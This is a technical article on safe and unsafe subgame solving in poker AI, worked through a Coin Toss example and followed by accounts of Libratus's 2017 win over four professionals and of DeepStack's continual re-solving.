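Player 2's correct strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. Playing then earns Player 1 an average of $0.50 with heads and loses $0.50 with tails, the same as selling, so Player 1 averages zero overall. Player 2 can't do any better, because Player 1 can always average zero by selling every coin. If Player 2 looked only at the guessing part of the game, they would see a fair coin and guess each side half the time. Playing would then earn Player 1 an average of zero with either side, so Player 1 could sell heads and play tails for an average of $0.25.

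If selling instead earned $0.50 with tails and lost $0.50 with heads, the correct strategy would be to guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing part of the game would have the same rules and payoffs. In poker, the opponent's other possible bets matter in the same way as the option to sell.

### Unsafe solving

To compare methods, Brown and Sandholm start from a deliberately poor blueprint in which Player 1 plays three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits the rest. Against this strategy, Player 1 earns an average of $0 by playing with heads and $0.50 by playing with tails. Player 1's best response is to sell with heads and play with tails, which earns $0.50 on average. The program is Player 2, and each method recomputes only Player 2's guess.

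*Unsafe solving* assumes that Player 1 has followed the blueprint so far. Under that assumption, 60% of the coins that Player 1 plays are heads, so the program always guesses heads. A real opponent can respond by selling heads and playing tails, which raises their average winnings to $0.75. Always guessing heads is the best reply to the assumed strategy, but it makes the program more exploitable than before.

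Claudico's river calculation was unsafe in this sense. Ganzfried and Sandholm had shown that such a method can fail even when the blueprint is an exact equilibrium. In their example, the second player in rock-paper-scissors chooses without seeing the first player's choice. If the solver assumes that the first player picks each option a third of the time, every reply has the same value, so the solver may return a strategy of always playing rock.

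They also proved that unsafe solving is reliable when the opponent can punish any seriously flawed strategy within the subgame. In rock-paper-scissors, the first player has no moves left in the subgame, but in poker both players usually have more bets to make. This may be why unsafe solving often works well in poker.

### Resolve

A *safe* method produces a strategy that is no more exploitable than the blueprint. Burch, Johanson and Bowling published the first of the methods discussed here, *Resolve*, in 2014. Resolve adds a choice at the start of the subgame. For each side of the coin, Player 1 can either enter the guessing game or take a fixed *alternative payoff*, equal to the most Player 1 could earn by entering with that side against the blueprint. In Coin Toss, these payoffs are $0 for heads and $0.50 for tails.

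In this modified game, the coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, as in the original. The program doesn't have to assume how often Player 1 plays with each side. In poker, this means it doesn't need to estimate the opponent's range, which Claudico had to do from translated bets. It does use its own range, which it can calculate from its own strategy.

The program's aim is to make entering no better than the alternative payoff for either side. This requires

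1 − 2h ≤ 0 and 2h − 1 ≤ 0.5,

so h must be between 1/2 and 3/4. Player 1 then can't earn more with either side than before, and the program's exploitability can't rise.

However, every guess in this range is an equally good solution to Resolve, and so is the blueprint itself, with its pointless forfeits. Resolve was originally meant to save memory, not to improve on the blueprint. A program could store only the payoffs at the start of a subgame and reconstruct a strategy when it needed one. Resolve is still used, for example in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026).

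### Maxmargin

*Maxmargin*, from 2016, looks for the largest improvement it can guarantee for every side of the coin. The *margin* for a side is its alternative payoff minus what Player 1 can earn with it in the new subgame. In Coin Toss, the margins are

- heads: 0 − (1 − 2h) = 2h − 1
- tails: 0.5 − (2h − 1) = 1.5 − 2h.

The smaller margin is largest when both are equal at $0.25, which happens at h = 5/8. Player 1's best response is still to sell heads and play tails, but the average falls from $0.50 to $0.375.

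To find this solution with an algorithm such as CFR, the program subtracts the alternative payoffs from the subgame's payoffs and lets Player 1 choose which side to start with. Player 1 picks the side with the smallest margin, so Player 2 has to raise that margin as far as possible.

### Reach solving

Maxmargin still makes Player 2 guard against a mistake that a good opponent wouldn't make. Under the blueprint, when Player 1 has heads, selling is worth $0.50 and playing is worth $0, so playing gives up $0.50, which Brown and Sandholm call a *gift*. Player 2 can let Player 1 earn up to $0.50 more with heads in the guessing game without making playing better than selling, and can use this freedom to defend against tails.

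*Reach solving* adds the gift to the alternative payoff. This raises the payoff for heads to $0.50. The payoff for tails stays at $0.50 because playing was already the better choice. Both Resolve and Maxmargin can use these new payoffs. The table shows the results if selling ends the game immediately.

| Method | Guesses heads | Player 1's best average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50%, with 25% forfeits | $0.50 |
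| Unsafe | 100% | $0.75 |
| Resolve | 50% to 75% | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | $0.375 |
| Reach-Resolve | 25% to 75% | $0 to $0.50 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 50% | $0.25 |
| Equilibrium | 25% | $0 |

The equilibrium guess of 25% is now one of the permitted solutions, although Reach-Resolve may return a worse one. (At this point, Brown and Sandholm's text gives the better guess as 75% heads. This appears to be a slip, because with their payoffs Player 1 could still average $0.50 against it.)

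The program also has to avoid using the same gift twice. Suppose that after Player 1 plays, a public coin flip sends the players to one of two identical guessing games, and the blueprint guesses each side half the time in both. If the program re-solves only one of them, it can always guess tails there. When Player 1's own coin is heads, playing then earns $1 in that game and an average of nothing in the other, so it is worth $0.50 overall, the same as selling. But if the program always guesses tails in both games, playing with heads is worth $1, more than selling. A program that solves whichever subgame comes up in effect solves all of them, so it has to divide the gift between them.

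A gift can also disappear if, for example, the program re-solves the part of the game after a sale and selling becomes less valuable than the blueprint suggested. For their strongest guarantee, Brown and Sandholm count only gifts measured against actions that end the hand immediately, such as folding, because later re-solving can't change the value of those actions.

### Better estimates of the payoffs

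The strict versions of Resolve and Maxmargin compare the new strategy with the blueprint. If the blueprint is poor, the opponent's alternative payoffs are high, so the new strategy can easily match the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm get better results by estimating what each of the opponent's hands would earn if both players played well.

A weak strategy can still provide a good estimate of a player's expected winnings. In flop hold'em, a version of the game that ends after the betting on the flop, an abstraction 0.02% the size of the full game produced strategies that opponents could beat by 112 mbb/h in one seat and 21 in the other. But its estimate of the second player's expected winnings was 35 mbb/h, close to the true value of about 37.

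Using estimates removes the guarantee that exploitability won't rise, and the solver may also treat the estimates as more precise than they are. Suppose the estimated payoffs for two hands are 1 and 10. One strategy holds them to 0.99 and 9.99, and another to 1.01 and 0. The second is almost certainly better, but a strict method rejects it because 1.01 exceeds 1. Brown and Sandholm therefore treat each payoff as uncertain, with a bell-shaped spread around the estimate, so that tiny violations matter less. They call these *distributional* payoffs.

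They first tested the methods on errors from card abstraction. They solved versions of hold'em that end after the flop or turn, with hands grouped into buckets in the last round, then re-solved that round without the grouping. The table shows the exploitability of some of the resulting strategies in mbb/h. Both flop columns come from the larger of their two flop games.

| Method | Flop, 200 buckets | Flop, 30,000 buckets | Turn, 20,000 buckets |
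|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 65.6 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Resolve | 179.6 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 134.0 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Resolve with estimates | 52.6 | 30.1 | 76.4 |
| Estimates, distributional and Reach | 49.3 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving beat the strict safe methods in two of these columns, but in the third it made a good blueprint almost ten times as exploitable. The combined method in the last row did best in all three. Plain estimates, which give up strict safety, did worse than strict Resolve in one case.

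Reach solving added little to Maxmargin here because the program had to divide each gift among 1,755 possible flops, including many where it did not help. Multiplying the gifts to compensate usually reduced exploitability further but weakened the guarantee. In one test, multiplying them by 100,000 gave a worse result than ignoring them.

### Replying to an off-tree bet

The same methods can replace action translation. When the opponent makes an off-tree bet, the program builds a subgame that starts immediately after that bet, with the real pot and stacks. The subgame covers every hand either player could hold, but it may still include only a few sizes for later bets.

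The program then needs an alternative payoff for each of the opponent's hands. The blueprint has no reply to the actual bet, and therefore no payoffs for it, so the program uses what each hand would have earned if the opponent had chosen the best trained action at that point. The program solves the modified game and adds the solution to its blueprint, which now contains a reply to the actual bet. If the opponent makes another off-tree bet later in the hand, the program repeats the process from the expanded blueprint, which is why the method is called *nested*.

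The payoffs come from the trained actions because those actions were the opponent's alternatives to the off-tree bet. If no hand can earn more from the off-tree bet than from the best of these alternatives, the bet gives the opponent no advantage. *DeepStack* proves that any strategy meeting this condition leaves the program no more exploitable than before, provided the payoffs are exact best-response values against its strategy.

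The clairvoyance game with a pot of 1 and a stack of 2 is small enough to work through by hand. The program has trained on a check and a bet of 2, and it calls the bet one time in three. Counting the pot as part of the payoff, a winning hand earns 1 + 2/3 = 5/3, and a losing hand earns 0. Now the opponent bets 1. If the program calls with probability c, a winning hand earns 1 + c and a losing hand that bluffs earns 1 − 2c. The program therefore needs

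1 + c ≤ 5/3 and 1 − 2c ≤ 0,

which means calling between 1/2 and 2/3 of the time. This is exactly the range that Ganzfried proved safe. Resolve can return any rate in the range, and Maxmargin returns 5/9.

The pseudo-harmonic mapping also gives a safe rate here, 1/2, because its formula comes from this game. Subgame solving doesn't depend on that formula, and it can also calculate when to raise and how to play the rest of the hand, starting from the correct pot size.

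### The inexpensive and expensive methods

Brown and Sandholm call this method *inexpensive* because it solves only what follows the actual bet. It can't use unsafe solving, which requires the probability that the opponent would make the bet with each hand. The blueprint doesn't include these probabilities for a bet it doesn't contain.

The *expensive* method starts just before the off-tree bet. It adds the bet to the opponent's options and solves again for all of them, including the actions the opponent didn't take. This gives the solver the probabilities that unsafe solving needs, but the calculation is much larger. If the off-tree bet is the first action of the hand, the program has to solve the entire game again.

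### What the guarantee covers

Neither method is strictly safe when it uses estimated payoffs. To get a strict guarantee for the inexpensive method, the program could use action translation to define its current reply to the off-tree bet, then calculate how much each of the opponent's hands could win against that reply. But this would take a lot of computation, and the guarantee would be weak because translation is so exploitable.

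Brown and Sandholm prove a different result for Maxmargin with estimated payoffs. If σ* is the least exploitable strategy that the program could reach by changing only its play inside the subgames, then its actual exploitability is at most

exploitability of σ* + 2Δ.

Δ is the largest error in the estimated payoff for any of the opponent's hands at the start of any subgame. One Δ covers estimates that are too high, which let the opponent earn too much. The other covers estimates that are too low, which may set targets that no strategy can meet. The proof applies to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, the subgames don't overlap, and both players see every action. Poker satisfies the last condition because only the cards are hidden.

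The bound depends on the worst error, even if it's for a hand that rarely comes up. An error of one big blind for one hand in one subgame makes 2Δ equal to 2,000 mbb/h, more than the loss from always folding. In full hold'em, nobody can calculate Δ without already knowing σ*. The theorem shows that better estimates improve the guarantee, but it doesn't give a useful number for a real program.

A poor choice of trained bets can cause errors, as an example from the clairvoyance game shows. Suppose the program has trained only on a check and a half-pot bet, which it calls two times out of three. It estimates that a winning hand earns 4/3, but with a stack of 2 the correct value is 5/3, so Δ is 1/3. If the opponent now bets 2, the program would have to call at most 1/6 of the time to hold winning hands to 4/3, but at least 1/3 of the time to stop bluffs from making a profit, so no calling rate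 can do both.

Maxmargin compromises by calling 4/15 of the time. This raises the opponent's average by 0.033 chips, from 0.333 to 0.367, although the theorem would allow an increase of 0.667. Resolve gives the correct rate of 1/3 despite the bad estimate, because it minimises the opponent's total over both hands rather than focusing on the worst shortfall. Brown and Sandholm also found that Resolve generally did far better than Maxmargin with estimated payoffs.

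"Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games" found that a blueprint usually needs only a few near-optimal actions to provide good estimates. The program still needs a sensible list of trained bets, but the list no longer has to include a bet close to every one an opponent might make.

### The 0.75-pot test

Brown and Sandholm compared subgame solving with translation in a form of flop hold'em that allowed bets of 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot. The players could make one bet before the flop, with no raises, and up to three bets or raises on the flop. Neither player's strategy grouped any hands.

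One player could use all three bet sizes, while the other had a blueprint without the 0.75-pot bet. Each time the first player made that bet, the second either translated it or solved a new subgame for the rest of the hand. The new subgame also left out the 0.75-pot bet, so the second player had to solve another if the first used it again. The table shows how exploitable the second player was with each method.

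| Reply to a 0.75-pot bet | Version | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-harmonic mapping | – | 1,465 |
| Resolve | Inexpensive | 150.2 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | Expensive | 149.2 |
| Unsafe | Expensive | 148.3 |
| Maxmargin | Inexpensive | 122.0 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | Inexpensive | 119.1 |

Even the worst form of subgame solving was about a tenth as exploitable as the mapping. The differences between the forms were small in comparison, so most of the benefit came from computing a reply to the actual bet. The version of Reach-Maxmargin that used more computation did worse than the one that used less.

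Maxmargin beat Resolve in this test even though both used estimates. Brown and Sandholm thought the estimates were probably quite accurate here, so they did not test distributional payoffs.

### What one missing bet size can show

The test's main strength is that it isolates the reply to off-tree bets, which Lisý and Bowling couldn't do with the competition programs. The game was small enough to calculate exploitability directly, and the test used no card abstraction, which could have confounded the result.

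The mapping lost a surprising amount for a bet so close to two trained sizes. If the blueprint calls those sizes at the break-even rates, the mapping gives exactly the right calling rate for a single 0.75-pot bet. But the opponent could make up to three such bets in a hand, one before the flop and two on it. Each one multiplies the pot by 2.5 when the program calls, while in the program's model it multiplies the pot by either 2 or 3.

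If the program doesn't raise, three of these bets multiply the real pot by about 15.6, but can multiply the pot in the model by anything from 8 to 27. Raises may add to the loss, because the mapping's derivation covers only calling and folding. The test doesn't show how much each problem contributed.

Full hold'em has two more betting rounds, in which these errors could keep growing, and opponents can make bets far from any trained size. The test may therefore understate how much translation hurts a full-scale program. Full Cards also lost heavily to off-tree bets, which suggests the same, although that program had only two bet sizes and used hard translation.

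The figures of 119 to 150 mbb/h for subgame solving are harder to apply to a full-scale program. The test player could always solve the rest of the hand without grouping cards, but in full hold'em, a subgame that starts before the flop is nearly as large as the game itself. The estimates would also be less reliable if the nearest trained bets were further from the actual bet. The opponent in the test could use only one off-tree size, so the results don't show how well the method handles an opponent who can bet any amount.

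The test also doesn't show how exploitable the player would have been after training on the 0.75-pot bet. Some of the remaining 119 mbb/h may come from the blueprint itself, and no reply to off-tree bets would remove that part. At most, the test shows that subgame solving left the player about ten times less exploitable than translation did under the same conditions, not that a full-scale program using it would lose only about 120 mbb/h to a best response.

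The main practical obstacle was the amount of computation required. Libratus, which beat four professionals in 2017, used nested subgame solving from the turn onwards. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) reports that solving in real time took too much computation for Libratus in the first half of the game. It proposes stopping the calculation partway through the hand and estimating the value of what follows, which greatly reduces the computation with little loss of quality. Pluribus later used the same idea.

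### Choosing among the safe solutions

Resolve's modified game has many solutions, and the original method has no rule for choosing the best one. In Coin Toss, guessing heads anywhere from 50% to 75% of the time is equally good in the modified game, but the most Player 1 can average in the real game ranges from $0.25 to $0.50, depending on the frequency chosen. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) addresses this problem.

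This problem arises because the opponent in the modified game may never enter the subgame with some hands. The program's replies to those hands then don't affect the solution, even if the replies are irrational, but the same hands may turn up often in the real game.

The remedy is to make the opponent enter the subgame with every hand. Each hand has a minimum probability of entering, equal to a tiny number ε multiplied by a weight, and the solution is the limit as ε approaches zero. This keeps the strategy safe and rules out poor replies to hands that would otherwise never enter. Kubíček and colleagues recommend taking the weights from the blueprint, so that hands more likely to reach the subgame get larger weights. This requires only small changes to CFR or linear programming.

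In Coin Toss, the blueprint has Player 1 play more often with heads than with tails, so the method has Player 2 guess heads 75% of the time, which is as close to the unsafe answer of 100% as the safety condition allows. This removes the forfeits, but Player 1 can still average $0.50, so exploitability doesn't fall. If the blueprint had Player 1 play more often with tails, the method would have Player 2 guess heads 50% of the time, cutting the average to $0.25. The method is safe in both cases, but its benefit depends on how well the blueprint describes the opponent.

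Researchers had generally considered Maxmargin an improvement on Resolve, yet several teams had found that Resolve worked better in practice. Obscuro, a program for a form of chess with hidden pieces, solves both versions and chooses between them. The usual explanation for Resolve's better results was that inaccurate estimates hurt Maxmargin more. Kubíček and colleagues prove that Maxmargin can do worse even when all the payoffs are exact, because it may exclude the best of the safe solutions. In Coin Toss, for example, Maxmargin has Player 2 guess heads 62.5% of the time, which leaves Player 1 with $0.375, compared with only $0.25 if Player 2 guesses heads 50% of the time, as Resolve permits.

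If a blueprint is bad enough, no safe solution can fix it. Suppose the blueprint for rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. Scissors then loses every time, and the safety condition requires that it do no better against the new strategy. Only a strategy that always plays rock meets this condition, so both Resolve and Maxmargin return the blueprint, which an opponent can beat every time with paper.

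Kubíček and colleagues tested their refinement in three small games: Leduc hold'em, the bluffing game Liar's dice, and Goofspiel, in which players bid numbered cards for prizes. For each game, they used 25 blueprints from different stages of CFR training and 20 random ones. They then solved every subgame from a fixed point onwards and measured the exploitability of the combined strategy.

The refinement never increased exploitability and often reduced it, in some cases by more than half. The gains were larger for Resolve than for Maxmargin, and in Leduc hold'em the refined Resolve did better than Maxmargin. Unsafe solving worked well with poor blueprints but got worse as the blueprints improved. Resolve with weights from the blueprint performed about as well as unsafe solving and kept its safety guarantee. CFR needed more iterations to converge on the refined solution, but stopping early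 gave results no worse than those of ordinary Resolve.

In a separate test, the methods played one another in larger versions of Goofspiel and Liar's dice. Each method searched only one move ahead and used estimated values for the rest of the game. Unsafe solving did well in Goofspiel and badly in Liar's dice, while Maxmargin did the reverse. Resolve with blueprint weights did well in both games.

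These results don't yet show how much the refinement would help against unusual bet sizes. The tests used a version of Leduc hold'em that fixes the size of every raise, so there are no off-tree bets. Kubíček and colleagues leave full Texas hold'em for future work.

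## Libratus against four professionals, 2017

In January 2017, less than two years after Claudico's defeat, Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus beat four top heads-up players by 147 mbb/h over 120,000 hands. It used nested subgame solving on the last two betting rounds but still translated most off-tree bets on the first two.

Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, divide Libratus into three modules. The first computed a blueprint before the match, and the second solved subgames during play. The third ran in the background and added some of the players' bet sizes to the blueprint.

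### Before the flop and on the flop

On the first two rounds, Libratus played from its blueprint, which did not group any cards on those rounds. Most of the trained bet sizes were simple fractions or multiples of the pot. The designers chose them based on the sizes the best earlier programs had used in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. For some decisions early in the hand, an algorithm adjusted the sizes until it could find no better ones nearby.

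When an opponent made an off-tree bet on these rounds, Libratus rounded it to a nearby trained size. Brown and Sandholm don't name the rounding rule in the main text, so it is unclear whether the translation was hard or soft. They relied on a long list of sizes to keep the error small. In a shorter paper, *Libratus* (2017), they add that the blueprint had more sizes for the opponent than for the program, because the program had to translate only the opponent's bets.

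Training on more bet sizes can make a program's estimate of the pot much more accurate. If a program has trained on bets of 50% and 100% of the pot and calls a bet of 75%, the pot size in its model is off by 20%. With trained sizes of 70% and 80%, the error is only 4%.

Libratus would have had to simplify a new subgame heavily to solve it this early in the hand, and Brown and Sandholm judged that the resulting strategy would probably be no better than the blueprint.

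They made an exception when nobody could bet or raise again, such as when Libratus faced an all-in bet. Claudico faced such a decision when it folded ace-four. Libratus would have computed a new reply instead of looking one up for the wrong pot size. The calculation would still have used values from the blueprint, which earlier rounding can make slightly inaccurate.

### From the turn onwards

On the turn and river, Libratus always solved the rest of the game in real time instead of playing its blueprint. The blueprint covered those rounds only roughly, grouping 55 million possible hands on the turn into 2.5 million buckets and 2.4 billion on the river into 1.25 million. Libratus used this part of the blueprint to estimate how much each of the opponent's hands could expect to win. It then solved the rest of the game without grouping any cards, using 50 nodes of a supercomputer for each game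 in progress. It solved a new subgame every time the opponent bet, so a turn decision like Claudico's king-ten fold would have had its own calculation.

Libratus's first calculation on the turn used unsafe subgame solving, as Claudico's did on the river. Brown and Sandholm chose this method because it needed less stored information and often worked well. All later calculations in the hand used safe solving. If Libratus had rounded a bet before the turn, the first calculation could start with a wrong estimate of the opponent's range.

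At the start of this process, Libratus also raised or lowered all its own bet sizes for the rest of the hand by the same random percentage, up to 8%. With 1,000 chips in the pot, a pot-sized bet could be anything from 920 to 1,080. The players therefore had to keep adjusting to new sizes, while Libratus could compute a response to any size they bet.

### The river menus

Farina and Sandholm (2021) tested faster solving methods on eight river subgames from the match. Their paper, *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games*, lists the bets that Libratus considered. The table gives these bets as multiples of the pot. Both players could also go all in at any point, and the number of raises was unlimited.

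| Situation | Libratus's bets | Opponent's bets |
|---|---|---|
| First to act | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0.35, 0.65, 1 |
| After a check | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| Facing a bet | 0.4, 0.7, 1.1, 2 | 0.7, 1.1 |
| Facing one raise | 0.4, 0.7, 2 | 0.7 |
| Facing further raises | 0.7 | 0.7 |

On the river, Libratus considers fewer bet sizes for the opponent than for itself, whereas the blueprint considers more for the opponent. This is probably because Libratus no longer had to translate the opponent's bets. Suppose the pot is 1,000 chips, Libratus checks, and the opponent bets 3,000. When Libratus decided to check, it considered only opponent bets of 500, 750, 1,000 and all-in, so the check may have been a slight mistake. But it then solves a new subgame that includes the bet of 3,000, so its reply is based on the correct pot and the correct amount to call.

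Even with these short lists, the eight subgames had between about 50 million and 480 million possible endings, mainly because Libratus treated every pair of private cards separately. Claudico's river solver had grouped them.

Treating hands separately also made very large bets less risky than they had been for Claudico. Libratus could bet eight times the pot and choose its bluffs by their blockers. Card Player gives the example of a player who holds the ace of spades and a red four when three of the public cards are spades. The player has only ace-high, but the opponent can't have the best flush, so the hand is a good candidate for a huge bluff.

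### Adding bets overnight

The third module dealt with the rounding that remained before the flop. Each day, Libratus recorded which sizes the four players bet most often on the first round, counting all their hands together. It then chose sizes to add based on how often the players had used each one and how far it was from the nearest trained size. Libratus had little to gain from computing a separate strategy for a popular raise only a few chips from a trained size, or for an unusual raise that a player had tried once.

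Libratus worked on three sizes a night, because the supercomputer could typically solve that many to reasonable accuracy in 24 hours. In the morning, it added the ones whose strategies had stabilized enough. Brown and Sandholm don't give the total, but three sizes on each of the 19 nights between playing days would make 57 at most. The module used about 3 million core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour), half as many as the original blueprint and more than 50,000 for each size added.

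The program solved each new branch much as it solved subgames during play. In one version of the method, the simulated opponent could choose between the new bet size and a standard one, and so could use them with different hands. If the new size were the only bet available, the simulated opponent would use it for every hand worth betting, and the program's reply might be wrong against a player who saved that size for strong hands.

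The other version, which Brown and Sandholm call riskier and even exploitative, left out the standard size. Libratus used that version's results only if the opponent chose the new size most of the time.

Once the blueprint had a branch for a bet size, Libratus used it for bets of that size and nearby sizes. But the module looked only for first-round bet sizes, so even on the last day of the match, Libratus could round an off-tree bet on the flop.

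### Filling gaps without modelling the opponent

Programs that learn from their opponents usually look for mistakes. If a player folds too often, for example, the program bluffs more. But this unbalances its own strategy, and the player can profit by calling more. To avoid that risk, Brown and Sandholm had the overnight module use the players' bets to decide which parts of the game to solve, and then look for an equilibrium strategy there.

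Suppose the players often raised to 275 chips, and the nearest raises Libratus had trained on were 250 and 300. Libratus would compute a reply to 275 that should hold up against anyone who makes that raise. It would not estimate whether these four players raised to 275 with too many weak hands.

The version without a standard bet size is a partial exception because it relies on the opponent's habit of using one size. Brown and Sandholm therefore claim only that Libratus did not exploit its opponents "to a first approximation".

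### Twenty days of play

Dong Kim and Jason Les had played against Claudico, and Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou joined them for the new match. The organisers again used duplicate scoring.

The prize fund was $200,000. Each of the four players was guaranteed $20,000, and they divided the remaining $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst performer among them. The fund was the same whether the humans won or lost, so players were paid for outperforming the other humans rather than for winning the match as a team.

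At the start, gamblers offered odds of 4 to 1 against Libratus. By the eighth day, they were betting on which human would lose the least. Libratus finished 1,766,250 chips ahead. The rates below assume that each professional played 30,000 hands.

| Player | Chips | mbb/h |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | −85,649 | −29 |
| McAulay | −277,657 | −93 |
| Chou | −522,857 | −174 |
| Les | −880,087 | −293 |

Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/h and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 70 to 225 mbb/h. The calculation treats the hands as independent, although both sides adapted during the match. They offer it mainly to give a sense of the variance. Even if the true standard error were 50% larger, the interval would still exclude zero.

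The individual results are much less certain. Each player's rate has a standard error of at least 80 mbb/h, so Kim's loss is compatible with a tie, and luck may explain much of the four players' ranking.

### What the players could find

The professionals studied Libratus throughout the match, as the 2015 team had studied Claudico, looking for weaknesses to exploit the next day. According to Brown and Sandholm, the overnight module made use of this search, because the bet sizes the players favoured showed where the blueprint might be weak.

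This is only indirect evidence that the players had found profitable bets. The module selected sizes by frequency and distance, not by how much the players had won with them, so a size could qualify because the players were testing it or liked it. Brown and Sandholm don't list the sizes in the paper or report the players' results with them. But Les confirmed that the team had found such bets against Claudico.

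Libratus's design determined how long the players could have exploited a weakness in its handling of unusual bet sizes. Before the flop, a weakness would have lasted a day, or longer if the players were using more than three new sizes at once. On the flop, it could have lasted the whole match. From the turn onwards, the players had no fixed thresholds to find, because Libratus solved the subgame again after each bet.

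There is no sign in the score that the search helped. After 16 days, Libratus led by 1,194,402 chips. Assuming the same number of hands each day, its win rate was about 124 mbb/h up to that point and about 238 mbb/h over the last four days. The increase could easily be luck rather than an effect of the overnight additions, because the difference is only slightly larger than its standard error.

Kim said during the match that it felt as if Libratus could see his cards. Afterwards, the team told Card Player, "We really got a beat-down."

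### How much of the win came from replacing translation

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* calls nested solving the key breakthrough behind Libratus's superhuman play. The match alone can't confirm this, because several things had changed since Claudico's match. Libratus had a more detailed blueprint, a faster solving algorithm, no card abstraction during play, varying bet sizes and nightly additions. Two of the four opponents were also new. The result against humans improved by about 239 mbb/h between the two matches, but nobody can say how much each change contributed.

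Before the match, Brown and Sandholm tested several versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 competition winner. The results show the separate effects of some of its components.

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint without rarely used actions on the turn and river | 18 ± 21 |
| Nested solving, with only Baby Tartanian8's trained bets | 59 ± 28 |
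| Nested solving, as in the match | 63 ± 28 |

The blueprint alone did no better than the old champion, Baby Tartanian8, so real-time solving was probably essential to beating the professionals. Solving added 67 mbb/h to the plain blueprint's result, or 41 to the edited one's. But nested solving both replaced translation and removed card abstraction on the turn and river, and the test doesn't separate their effects. Baby Tartanian8 did not choose its bets to exploit translation, so much of the gain may have come from playing the cards more accurately.

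The last two rows show how much Libratus gained when Baby Tartanian8 had to translate its bets. In the third row, Libratus used only bet sizes that Baby Tartanian8 had trained on. In the fourth, it could use its own sizes and won 4 mbb/h more, far less than the margin of error. Like the neutral opponents in the Alberta experiments, Libratus was not choosing its bets to exploit translation.

Brown and Sandholm's small-game test, in which nested solving cut exploitability by more than 90%, is much better evidence than the match for the effect of replacing translation. To measure that effect in the match, they would have needed professionals to play both Libratus and an otherwise identical version that translated bets on the turn and river. The match did show that the method worked at full scale against experts who could bet any amount and had 20 days to look for weaknesses.

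Libratus also won while rounding bets on the first two rounds, so its long list of bet sizes and the regular additions to it kept losses from translation low enough for it to beat these four players. A best response might still have exploited this rounding heavily, particularly on the flop, where the overnight module added no sizes.

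## DeepStack and its successors: search with learned values

Before the turn, Libratus rounded most off-tree bets because subgames that early in the hand were too large to solve well. DeepStack, whose match against professionals ended a month before Libratus's began, searches only part of the way through the hand and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the rest. This makes the calculation small enough to repeat at every decision, starting with the first, so DeepStack has no blueprint and never translates bets.

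### What DeepStack stores between decisions

DeepStack uses a method called *continual re-solving*. Besides the public cards and the chips, it stores its own range and a *counterfactual value* for each hand the opponent could hold. This value is how much the opponent could expect to win from this point if they had played to reach it with that hand.

At each decision, DeepStack solves a modified game like the one in Resolve, with the stored values as the alternative payoffs. It picks an action from the solution and discards the rest of the strategy. It then updates the two lists as follows:

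- When DeepStack acts, it replaces the opponent's values with the ones it has just computed for that action, and adjusts its own range by Bayes' rule.
- When a public card arrives, it switches to the values it computed for that card and removes hands that are no longer possible from its range.
- When the opponent acts, it changes nothing.

DeepStack doesn't need to translate bets because the opponent's action leaves both lists unchanged. Suppose the pot is 100 chips on the flop and DeepStack checks. Its search included only a check, a pot-sized bet and all-in for the opponent, and found that one of the opponent's possible hands would earn 40 chips from the best of these. The opponent then bets 37. DeepStack starts a new search with 137 chips in the pot and 37 to call, and looks for a strategy that keeps this hand from earning more than 40 chips and every other hand from earning more than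 its own stored value. If it finds one, the opponent gains nothing by betting 37.

This is the same reasoning as in the less compute-intensive form of nested subgame solving, except that Libratus takes the opponent's values from its blueprint, while DeepStack takes them from its own previous search.

DeepStack does not need an estimate of the opponent's range in theory, but it uses one from its previous search to speed up its first decision in each round. If the opponent has already acted in that round, DeepStack uses the estimate in a way that keeps the method's guarantee. If DeepStack acts first, it makes the opponent in its search enter with a hand from the estimated range 90% of the time, so the guarantee is lost if the estimate is wrong.

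### A short list of bets

Before the flop and on the flop, DeepStack searches to the end of the betting round and then uses its networks. On the turn it searches to the end of the hand, grouping hands into buckets for the river. On the river it solves the rest of the hand without a network. The table shows the bet sizes in each search, as multiples of the pot. Each search also includes fold, call and all-in.

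| Round | DeepStack's next action | Opponent's reply | Later actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Flop | 0.5, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn | 0.5, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| River | 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.5, 1, 2 | 1 |

These lists limit the bets DeepStack can make and the future bets included in its search, but not the opponent's current bet, which is already part of the position where the search starts. A search covers about 10 million decision points and takes less than five seconds on one graphics card.

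The developers tested how much a short list of bet sizes distorts the values, using 100 random river positions and a reference solution with nine bet sizes. With only a pot-sized bet and all-in, the total error in the values was 25.5 mbb/h. Replacing the pot-sized bet with a half-pot bet raised the error to 58.2. Adding the half-pot bet while keeping the pot-sized bet also made the values worse, with an error of 41.4. Schnizlein and colleagues had seen in Leduc hold'em that adding a bet could do this. Also adding a double-pot bet reduced the error to 21.0, but made the search nearly six times as large as with only the pot-sized bet and all-in.

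### Why the network needs both ranges

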